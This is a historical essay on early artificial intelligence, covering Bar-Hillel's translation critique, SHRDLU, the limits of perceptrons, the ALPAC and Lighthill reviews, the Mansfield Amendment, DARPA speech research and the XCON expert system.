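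Bar-Hillel's colleagues tended to respond by asking why they couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He said this amounted to supplying it with a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them. The machine would have to make the right inference at the right moment, and no one had made a serious proposal for how it could.

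Bar-Hillel also illustrated with numbers his complaint that translation researchers had mistaken the easy problems for most of the job. A twenty-word Russian sentence from a scientific article might have tens of thousands of possible renderings when the choices for each word are combined. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three possible renderings each, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations remain. Almost all the work then appears to be done, although a fifth of the words, the difficult ones, are still undecided. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that this last fifth would take a quarter of the effort already spent, and he expected it to take many times as much.

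The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occurred and was ready to believe they were rare in some scientific writing. He objected only to translation that was both fully automatic and as good as a qualified person's, and wanted researchers to build systems in which a human editor corrected the output. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that unaided machines would never approach human translators, even on technical material.

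Bar-Hillel was right that the missing knowledge lay outside the dictionary. He also assumed that somebody would have to write it down. In the 1980s the computer scientist Doug Lenat tried to do that in a project called Cyc (from "encyclopedia"). According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Lenat estimated that it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules without fulfilling that plan, perhaps partly because its builders could not keep so much knowledge consistent. This is fairly good evidence for Bar-Hillel's view of hand-written encyclopedias, but it doesn't show whether a machine could acquire the knowledge in some other way.

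### SHRDLU's table of blocks

Another response was to choose a world so small that a programmer could describe all of it, which also kept the search manageable. Marvin Minsky's students at MIT built a series of these "microworlds". The most famous was the one used by SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis.

Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, called it "clearly folly" to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation, so he chose "a tiny bit of the world". His program, SHRDLU, simulated a robot arm and a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The user typed English commands and questions on a teletype, and the program answered in ten or fifteen seconds while a screen showed the blocks moving. One part analysed the grammar, another interpreted the words, and a third made plans and deductions from a list of facts, such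 as that one block is red or that another supports a third. Winograd's main technical idea was to have these parts work together throughout.

One command in his published dialogue was to put "the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean putting a blue pyramid that is on a block into the box, or putting a blue pyramid onto a block already in the box. The program found no blue pyramid on a block, so it chose the second reading. It used a fact about the world to settle what the sentence meant, much as a reader does with Bar-Hillel's pen.

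It could do this because the list of facts was short and included every object on the table, so the program could check any reading of a sentence against the whole scene. Hardly any words had competing meanings, because there was so little for them to refer to. In ordinary life nobody has a complete list of facts, and most of the difficulty lies in finding which of countless facts matter.

Two exchanges show how limited the program's knowledge was. Asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, since the scene contained no example. Told to stack up two pyramids, it tried and failed. Someone who has played with blocks knows that a pyramid won't balance on another's point, but SHRDLU had no information about points or balance. Winograd had also written separate code for each verb, so a larger world would have required new code for each new action as well as new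 facts.

Winograd knew that restricted problems could make a program look more capable than it was. In the same 1973 paper he warned that output "can be deceptive", and gave two earlier programs as examples. STUDENT solved algebra problems stated in English, but it treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as a fixed string and could not connect it with a question about how many people buy things from Tom. ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by matching patterns, so any sentence containing the word "mother" could bring the response "Tell me more about your family". Winograd thought his own program was different because it had a real model of its subject, which was true within the blocks world.

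Winograd later judged SHRDLU more harshly. According to Haigh, he said that he had carefully scripted the dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even among its blocks. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through the dialogue line by line. The program would probably answer a visitor's question if it was close to a scripted one, but he had not tried to make something other people could use. He thought the pressure to have something to demonstrate had hurt AI generally, and compared the results to Potemkin villages, with impressive fronts and too little behind them.

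Winograd wrote in *Thinking machines* that he had come to see more truth in AI's critics than in its enthusiasts. Hubert Dreyfus had put part of the blame on the digital computer itself. Winograd blamed the "patchwork rationalism" that guided the research rather than microcircuits or Boolean logic.

### What a perceptron cannot compute

Neural networks did not need a hand-written encyclopedia, but they had other limits. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron had a "retina" of input points, a middle layer of units with fixed connections to some of those points, and output units with adjustable weights. An output unit gives 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights does the task, training will find one after a finite number of corrections.

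For some tasks there is no such setting. The simplest is exclusive-or, which should give 1 when either of two inputs is on but not when both are. Let a single unit have inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and threshold *θ*, and suppose that it fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- With both inputs off it must not fire, so 0 ≤ *θ*.
- With only the first input on it must fire, so *w*₁ > *θ*.
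- With only the second input on it must fire, so *w*₂ > *θ*.
- With both inputs on it must not fire, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*.

The second and third conditions together give *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights can work.

Adding one unit between input and output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5. When one input is on, the output receives 1 and fires, but when both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

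A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or or most other yes-or-no functions of several inputs. It can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs, which is under 3 percent. The share keeps shrinking as inputs are added.

Neural network researchers knew about these limits early. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, found the exclusive-or example in a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins. Hawkins wrote that networks with several layers could compute any such function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt admitted in print that his simplest machine might fail to recognise a square if it appeared on a different part of the retina from the training examples. In 1962 he listed fifteen unsolved problems and called two of them, separating a figure from its background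 and recognising spatial relations, the "most baffling".

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Minsky and Seymour Papert turned such observations into theorems in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each middle unit took input from only a small part of the retina. The analysis needed some restriction of this kind because a middle unit connected to the whole retina could do the entire task itself.

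Minsky and Papert proved that a network can compute parity, or whether the number of lit points is odd or even, only if at least one middle unit is connected to every point on the retina. Another result concerned connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece, and the argument resembles the one for exclusive-or. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins it up, but changes at both ends leave it in two pieces. If no middle unit is connected to both ends, each change must add enough to the total to take it over the threshold. Making both changes adds both amounts, so the network wrongly reports that the broken figure is connected.

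Minsky and Papert pointed out in *Perceptrons* that an ordinary computer program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It starts at one lit point, marks all its lit neighbours, then their lit neighbours, and so on, and finally looks for any lit point left unmarked. This comparison favoured symbolic AI. H. D. Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people are no good at judging parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and the book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Since Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, Block thought the perceptron's failures did not count against him. His reply is fair for parity and tangled spirals, but less convincing for simple figures, where people see at once whether there are one or two.

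The book contained no comparable theorem about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to expect the virtues of the simple perceptron to carry over, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem. So the book did not show that deeper networks were unable to compute exclusive-or, parity or connectedness, or that nobody could train them. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that the book had misleadingly suggested that one-layer networks were central to the approach.

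Papert still didn't think much of the perceptron's successors. By then researchers had trained a small network with a hidden unit to compute exclusive-or, but it had needed 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. Papert asked whether one should be more impressed that the machine learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. His concern about the slow learning was reasonable, because a method that learns a tiny problem slowly might well be useless on a big one.

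### Did the book end the research?

Minsky claimed in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969 and that the book *Perceptrons* "put a stop to those". Olazaran, who interviewed many of the participants, dates the collapse of that research to several years before the book.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had a good rule for training one layer of a neural network and spent years looking for one that would train two. Widrow recalled that they tried repeatedly and never succeeded. Around 1965 he moved to adaptive antennas, where the same rule worked very well, and it was later used in telephone modems. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural network machine called Minos was running out by the mid-1960s. Charles Rosen, who led the work, recalled that each small advance was getting harder. His group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach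 them a symbolic programming language and went on to build the robot Shakey.

In his last years Rosenblatt was still building a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. Accounts of his funding differ. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, his main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book came out. But at a memorial tribute in 1971, a senior colleague at Cornell said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until a new law required military research money to serve military needs. By that account, the cut came at about the time the book appeared, but for an unrelated reason. Rosenblatt, the person most likely to answer Minsky and Papert, died in a boating accident in 1971.

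Rivalry played a part too. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the book, and to annoyance that money and effort were going into what he considered misguided applications. Minsky had also been arguing against perceptrons in public since the late 1950s, so if the research collapsed before the book came out, the book is less to blame, but he and Papert may still be partly responsible. Olazaran believes their arguments had done much of their damage by the mid-1960s.

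Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that Minsky and Papert's book came to count as proof against all neural networks because symbolic AI had risen to control the field's money and authority. His earlier thesis found nothing inherently more compelling in their criticism than in the replies to it. This seems right about their view of deeper networks, which was only a guess, but it understates the technical difficulty. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute group wanted deeper networks to work, and both gave the lack of a training method as a reason for stopping. More money might not have helped much. Marshall Yovits, another Navy official, thought that a larger perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the time, though he was hardly a neutral witness, since he had helped fund the work on a small scale.

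The book probably did more to keep newcomers out than to drive the pioneers away. AI textbooks of the period either omitted neural networks or, like Elaine Rich's in 1983, dismissed them in a couple of sentences, saying that none of the attempts had succeeded. Students who learned AI from these books had little reason to work on neural networks.

Backpropagation overcame the training problem, and more data and compute later made deep networks practical. Language programs overcame Bar-Hillel's obstacle by learning how people use words, using enormous quantities of text instead of a hand-written encyclopedia. This approach led to modern language models. The combinatorial explosion remains, but pruning and faster hardware let chess programs beat the best human players, and later programs used self-play (playing against copies of themselves) to learn which few moves were worth examining.

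## How reviews and new funding rules cut research money, 1966 to 1976

By the mid-1960s many researchers knew that their methods failed on larger problems, yet most sponsors kept funding them. Funding stopped for machine translation in the United States in 1966 and for basic AI research in Britain in 1973, in each case after a public body asked for an outside review and received a harsh one. American AI laboratories came under pressure in the same years, but largely because of a law that Congress had passed for other reasons.

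### ALPAC and machine translation

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on machine translation. He was acting for the NSF, the Defense Department and the CIA, which had funded the work over the previous decade. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. ALPAC published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

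ALPAC began by deciding that an agency could justify funding the research either as science relevant to its mission or because it would soon save money or improve a service. The committee concluded that the sponsors had mostly wanted practical translation, so it judged the work by that aim and studied how the American government got its Russian documents translated.

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal office that sent work out to freelancers, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 translators had registered for work with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less. The committee saw no point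 in trying "to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation".

Its cost figures came mainly from the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where a machine produced a draft and people who knew Russian corrected it. A thousand Russian words cost $36 this way, against $40 for the division's own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The division's own two figures left out overheads, and the machine's also left out the cost of the equipment. Over 70 percent of the $36 went on correcting the draft and putting the pages back together. The Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per thousand English words. (That gap is a little smaller than it looks, because Russian has no articles and an English version usually has more words.)

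In ALPAC's figures, machine translation cost twice as much as the cheapest human service but slightly less than the Air Force's own translators. Later summaries simplify this, as when Hutchins (2014) writes that ALPAC found machine translation twice as expensive as human translation.

The Air Force system was also slow, mostly because of editing, production and queues between steps rather than the computer itself. An average document took 109 days and an urgent one took 44, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

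To judge the accuracy of machine translation, ALPAC relied on a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people read the same Russian documents in three English versions (raw machine output, corrected machine output and a human translation). The table compares readers of the machine versions with readers of the human one.

| Version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
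|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Correcting the draft barely improved comprehension in the earth sciences, although it accounted for almost a third of the cost.

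ALPAC also printed samples from four programs that had translated the same Russian article on space biology. When one program could not choose between meanings, it printed them all, so its list of plants included "onion/bow", because the Russian word *luk* means both. The Air Force system also printed "onion/bow", but it more often chose a single meaning, and it translated the phrase for cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". These errors show that the ambiguity in Bar-Hillel's box and pen example also caused problems in ordinary scientific prose.

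Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, accepts that the quality was poor but criticizes how the committee handled some of its evidence. The committee did not mention that two of the four programs were still experimental prototypes. When it tested how translators felt about correcting machine output, eight found this harder than translating from scratch, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. But the report's main text quotes at length one translator who thought the results "most unhappy".

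One of ALPAC's calculations was more favourable to machine translation than its conclusion. Counting readers' time, it estimated that human translation was cheaper than raw machine output for any document with more than 20 readers, but that raw output was cheaper for documents with only a few readers, as many technical papers have. Nelson (1967), reporting for the journal *Science*, found that 16 to 20 scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had regularly used unedited machine translations for two years. They were satisfied because the pages came quickly, though the laboratory found the service no cheaper.

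ALPAC's best-known figure is the roughly $20 million that the government had spent in ten years on machine translation and "closely related subjects". The grants it listed total $19.8 million: $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks American research on translation itself received closer to $12 million or $13 million. ALPAC's total includes almost $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little direct connection with translation, and perhaps two-thirds of the Air Force's share went to developing computer equipment.

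The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on it, spread over four or five centres, in a statement that Academy officials printed at the front of the report. They had asked him for the statement because they feared that the report alone would lead agencies to cut everything.

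According to Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, spending on long-term research in computational linguistics fell instead of rising, and most American translation projects lost their funding. Three government-funded projects were left in 1973, and by late 1975 there were none.

It is less certain how much of this ALPAC caused. Translation projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's funding had stopped after 1963. Nelson wrote that sponsors had been growing pessimistic and spending less for four or five years. ALPAC's list of grants only partly supports this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but then jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year its Ohio system became fully operational. National Science Foundation grants rose by more than half between 1962 and 1964. The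 CIA had apparently given up before the committee reported, while the other sponsors were still undecided. Some funding had therefore been cut before the report, and ALPAC probably made the cuts widespread.

Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years. He also admitted that exaggerated claims had turned many people against the idea. Others in the field came to see some merit in the cut. In *The Future of MT*, Troike (1976) wrote that ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified, but he called the reduction timely because the existing programs had largely exhausted what was possible then. Government agencies kept using the old systems because nothing else could give them the gist of Russian documents as quickly.

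### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main sponsor of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications for AI research by the early 1970s. The largest group, at Edinburgh, wanted the expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, commissioned a report from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill wrote in his introduction that the chairman had asked for the report, though some accounts say Parliament did.

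Lighthill had no background in AI, which the council regarded as an advantage. He spent about two months reading and writing to researchers, and finished in July 1972. His expenses covered 39 days' work at £12.60 a day. The council published the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) with several replies.

He sorted the research into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** Machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or proving theorems.
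- **B, bridge activity, or building robots.** Machines and programs that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or using language, without doing a useful job.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system.** Models of the brain and mind that biologists and psychologists can test against data.

Lighthill thought that categories A (automation) and C (brain research) had clear aims and some respectable results. But he saw automation as closer to engineering, and brain research as closer to biology, than either was to the other. AI was therefore a single field only if category B connected them, and he judged B by what it contributed to A and C. In his view, B had contributed little and had disappointed more than either, so he doubted that AI was a coherent field.

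He also argued against the founders' hope of finding general methods. Twenty-five years of work had shown, he wrote, that a program succeeded only when its programmer gave it a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. He praised DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, for using such knowledge. Programs that relied on general logic ran into the combinatorial explosion, which soon cancelled the gains from faster machines.

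Programmers usually dealt with the combinatorial explosion by adding heuristics, rules that tell a program which possibilities to examine. Lighthill objected that these rules came from people. A chess program with a good rule for scoring positions was using a chess player's judgement, so its success was weak evidence of machine intelligence.

Lighthill pointed out that a British system for landing aircraft automatically used ordinary control engineering and had met a regulator's demand for a failure rate below one in ten million. He wrote that large expenditure on machines to recognise ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that robot builders could not yet match the coordination an octopus can learn. In a postscript, he highly praised SHRDLU, Winograd's blocks program, but added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

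### McCarthy, Michie and the council's steer

John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, published the most thorough reply, *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what AI researchers mainly did or ought to do, which was to study the structure of information and of problem solving for its own sake. For example, chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a computer, so a scientist can study looking ahead without trying to automate a job or explain the brain. Lighthill had assumed that AI research must serve industry or biology, and then concluded that it served neither very well.

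McCarthy also answered the landing example, pointing out that radio signals told the aircraft exactly where it was and that the runway was straight and guaranteed clear. He argued that landing on a dirt strip with no radio aids, and possibly with cows on it, would need AI. So would driving a car in ordinary surroundings, though he thought the techniques were nowhere near ready.

Lighthill blamed researchers for a "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". McCarthy replied that they had known about it from the beginning, and that the word "heuristic" normally referred to ways of reducing it. He was right about the history, but knowing about the problem did not reduce it. He did regret that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general methods for proving theorems.

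McCarthy's defence of the field as a whole holds up better. If studying problem solving is a worthwhile science, then a lack of products is weak evidence against it. The council still had to decide how much to spend on it compared with other sciences, and McCarthy himself called AI "only moderately successful" so far. He wrote that too many researchers had a computer do something new and published the fact without explaining how the program worked, a fault he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also wished that inventors of general schemes for intelligence would state their hopes more cautiously. He had bet £250 on how good chess programs would be by 1978, and lost when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest of them that year.

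Donald Michie, who had built up the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill was unqualified and hasty and had not consulted enough experts, especially abroad. He defended the group's work and asked for more money so that British researchers would have adequate computers. He and McCarthy argued with Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in 1973, and American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest.

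Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), based on Lighthill's and Michie's papers, found that the council gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer", so his report was less independent than it seemed. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, links this to the council's worries about the cost of American computers. Thomas Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM*, claiming that the council wanted a report that would justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

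The steer does not prove that the council dictated the conclusions. Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Anyone who knew his views could have guessed how he would judge a robot that stacked blocks, and the council may have influenced the outcome mainly by choosing him. Agar also found an irony in the origin of Lighthill's scheme. Michie had surveyed British computing research for the council in the mid-1960s and drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from this drawing, directly or indirectly.

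The Edinburgh researchers were divided. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had done much of the administration, left in 1970, and the others quarrelled over who should take on his duties and who could use the computers. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to studying the mind, sided with Lighthill in his published reply. He valued AI as a way of understanding human thought and coined the term "cognitive science" for this work. He moved to Sussex in 1974.

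Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after Lighthill's report. According to a standard history quoted by Muehlhauser, the government ended support in all but two universities. It is clear enough that funding fell, but properly measuring the cut would require the council's grants year by year. Lighthill denied that he had done lasting harm at Edinburgh. In 1982 he wrote that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines", but he was defending his own work, so this is weak evidence. That year, a review by Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, recommended substantially more staff and equipment for Edinburgh. Large-scale support for AI returned soon afterwards through the government's Alvey programme.

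### The Mansfield Amendment

In the United States, ARPA spent the 1960s funding groups it trusted, with which it had close ties, and let them decide how to use the money. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its information processing office, had taught at MIT, gave it large sums while at ARPA, and later rejoined its faculty to run the ARPA-funded Project MAC. By the mid-1970s, the agency was asking for projects with a military use. Histories often attribute the change to an act of Congress but disagree about when it passed.

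The Mansfield Amendment, named after Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), the defence authorization for fiscal year 1970. It barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The motive was political, since many in Congress during the Vietnam years thought the military had too much power over university research. Physics Today reported that researchers who justified their projects as militarily useful under the law might then have to defend them to militant students.

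At Mansfield's request, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, checked how the department had applied the rule. Its June 1970 report, *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 were using that year's money, and they accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the $379 million available for research. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of preventing tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit.

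ARPA disqualified none of its projects under the amendment that year, so it cancelled no AI grants on those grounds. It interpreted the amendment more broadly than the military services did, and fewer officials examined each decision. The auditors questioned some of its choices, including nearly $9.6 million for computer tools for behavioural science.

The strict wording applied only to that year's money. Congress replaced it on 7 October 1970 with a much weaker test, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Research and development projects* (2011). A project needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and the Secretary of Defense could decide whether it had one. Haigh, like some other writers, dates the law to 1973. The notes trace the requirement to 1970 and list no change in 1973, so Haigh's date is probably a mistake, although Congress may have put a similar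 restriction in another act.

The amendment can't by itself explain the cuts to AI, since it had removed nothing from ARPA's list and soon lost most of its force. But it could have changed what officials were willing to defend, because a programme manager who expected questions from Congress had good reason to prefer research with an obvious military purpose. Haigh describes a gradual shift in which DARPA attached more conditions to its money while the National Science Foundation took over more of the basic research. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pressed the AI laboratories to say what military use their work would have and how he could measure its progress.

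The Navy's stricter review also fits the Cornell colleague's account that the new law cost Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor, his funding. Navy reviewers first rejected 5 of 200 general physics projects, but their superiors raised the number to 47. Scientists funded by the Navy therefore faced a greater risk of losing their funding under the amendment than those with ARPA contracts.

### DARPA's speech understanding programme

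DARPA's speech research was an early example of the newer style of funding, with a fixed term and a measurable target. It began in 1971, when the agency was still called ARPA, with a budget of about $15 million over five years. A study group under Allen Newell had set the goal of having a computer understand connected speech by 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and several cooperative speakers in a quiet room, while misunderstanding fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The speech could be limited to a narrow subject and an artificial grammar.

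The contractors demonstrated their systems in 1976. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon, met the target with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstanding about 5 percent of sentences. Its designers had combined all the sentences its grammar allowed into one network of about 15,000 states. The program searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising candidates at each step. A system from the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman misunderstood more than half its test sentences, but it had a harder task because its grammar allowed many more words at each point.

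Carnegie Mellon was still in DARPA's speech programme in 1976, when it gave its most successful demonstration. This contradicts a popular story that DARPA cancelled the work in 1974. In that story, the agency wanted a system that a pilot could talk to, felt cheated when it discovered that Carnegie Mellon's understood words only in certain orders, and ended a contract worth $3 million a year. That figure also fits the whole programme better than one university's share.

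DARPA did refuse to fund a second five-year phase, and it did not return to large-scale speech research until the Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s. Some contractors also left the programme before it ended, which may be why some accounts give an earlier date. DARPA was understandably disappointed, because Harpy met the written specification but was not a system it could use. Harpy relied on a network containing every permitted sentence and was far from being able to follow ordinary conversation.

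### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Machine translation in the United States clearly had a winter, because disappointment with it reduced both funding and interest. Government money for research had disappeared within ten years of the ALPAC report, and Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards an interest in the subject was "almost shameful". British AI research probably had a winter too, at least in the basic work that Lighthill criticized. Whether American AI as a whole had one is disputed.

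The best evidence against a general winter is Haigh's count of members in SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. Membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled, from 1,241 to 3,500, by mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years. General growth in computing does not explain the increase, because the ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

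Haigh also looked at how often the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in Google's collection of English-language books. Its use stalled in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age, then recovered by 1970 and rose steadily until 1980. This count and SIGART membership both suggest that interest in AI grew during the supposed winter. But they are weak evidence about funding, because students could join SIGART without a grant and the count included books that attacked AI as well as books that praised it.

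The strongest witness on funding for the same side is Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of the field. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Nilsson accepts that the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report "caused difficulties for basic AI research during the 1970s". But he says that the promise of applications kept up overall funding from government and industry, and he calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which depended on military contracts, and was among those who wrote to Flowers about Lighthill, so he had reason to notice any collapse in funding. But steady overall funding could conceal a large shift from basic research to applications, which basic researchers would have experienced as a cut.

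Memories from the laboratories suggest the opposite. Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, found the MIT laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on complicated problems. His account is evidence that people at MIT thought progress in what their programs could do had stalled, but it doesn't show that the laboratory had run out of money.

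The leading laboratories strongly influenced how people remember the decade. Haigh notes that at the main international AI conference in 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, six of the nine invited papers came from McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and researchers trained by Simon or his students. People at these laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. They felt the loss most when DARPA attached conditions to its grants, and histories of the field came to reflect their experience, although much of the growth was happening at smaller groups elsewhere.

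The evidence that a few American laboratories lost money and freedom is stronger than the evidence for a winter across American AI. Those losses came partly from Congress's dislike of military influence on universities, a separate cause from disappointment with AI. A fuller answer would need yearly spending figures for all the agencies and companies. Haigh's two measures do not count money, and he offers them only as a first step.

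## How the market for expert systems collapsed

By the end of the 1970s DARPA was funding specific projects more often than whole laboratories, and American AI researchers began looking to industry for money. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, Phillips (1999) traces the start of that industry partly to this change. By then the researchers could sell expert systems, programs that each kept to one narrow subject, where hand-written rules could replace a long search. A computer factory began using one in 1980.

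### How an expert system works

An expert system stores its knowledge as a list of if-then rules, separate from the program that uses them. That program, called an inference engine, works out which rules apply to a case and carries them out. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrast this with an ordinary payroll program, which contains tax rules but can use them only to work out pay. If an employee wants to know how two more deductions would change the tax bill, somebody has to rewrite the program. With the rules stored separately, an inference engine could use them to calculate pay or answer the employee's question.

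An inference engine can work backwards from a possible conclusion or forwards from the facts. MYCIN, which Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built to diagnose blood infections, worked backwards, looking for rules that would support a conclusion and checking whether their conditions held. XCON worked forwards from the facts of a customer's order.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon (not Drew McDermott, the Yale professor who warned of an AI winter) built XCON, originally called R1, for the computer maker DEC. DEC let customers combine parts freely, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. An order for its VAX-11/780 had about 90 components, and roughly one order in five lacked something the machine needed. Technical editors at the factories checked each order and drew a plan for the people who assembled it. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this job with ordinary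 software.

*R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program laid out an order for a VAX computer. A database held the properties of the 420 parts available for the VAX, and a working memory held the order and as much of the layout as the program had finished. On each cycle, the program compared every rule's conditions with the working memory, picked one rule whose conditions held, and carried out its action. This changed the memory, so different rules might match on the next cycle. One rule applied when a disk drive with two ports was waiting for a place and two controllers of the right type had nothing attached. It connected the drive to both controllers and recorded that each now had one device. An average order took 1,056 cycles and two and a half minutes of computer time.

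At a typical step, about three rules could come next. A program that explored those choices blindly over 1,000 steps would face 3¹⁰⁰⁰ paths, a number with 478 digits. XCON avoided this combinatorial explosion because the parts could be placed in an order where the conditions in its rules were enough to pick an acceptable next step, and it never had to undo one. The exception was the sequence of modules along one shared data channel, where it sometimes had to try a few arrangements.

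McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, explains where the rules came from. After several days at DEC and a close reading of two manuals, he wrote a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. Then he gave it harder ones and showed the results to DEC's specialists. They couldn't list everything they knew in advance, but they could spot a mistake and say what the program should have done, and each correction tended to bring several new rules with it. Within five months XCON had about 750. Special cases had needed twice as many rules as the basic task, much as Bar-Hillel had warned translation researchers about the last fifth of the words. (The usual figure of 480 rules for the first version counts only those about configuring computers. The 1980 paper gives 772 in all.)

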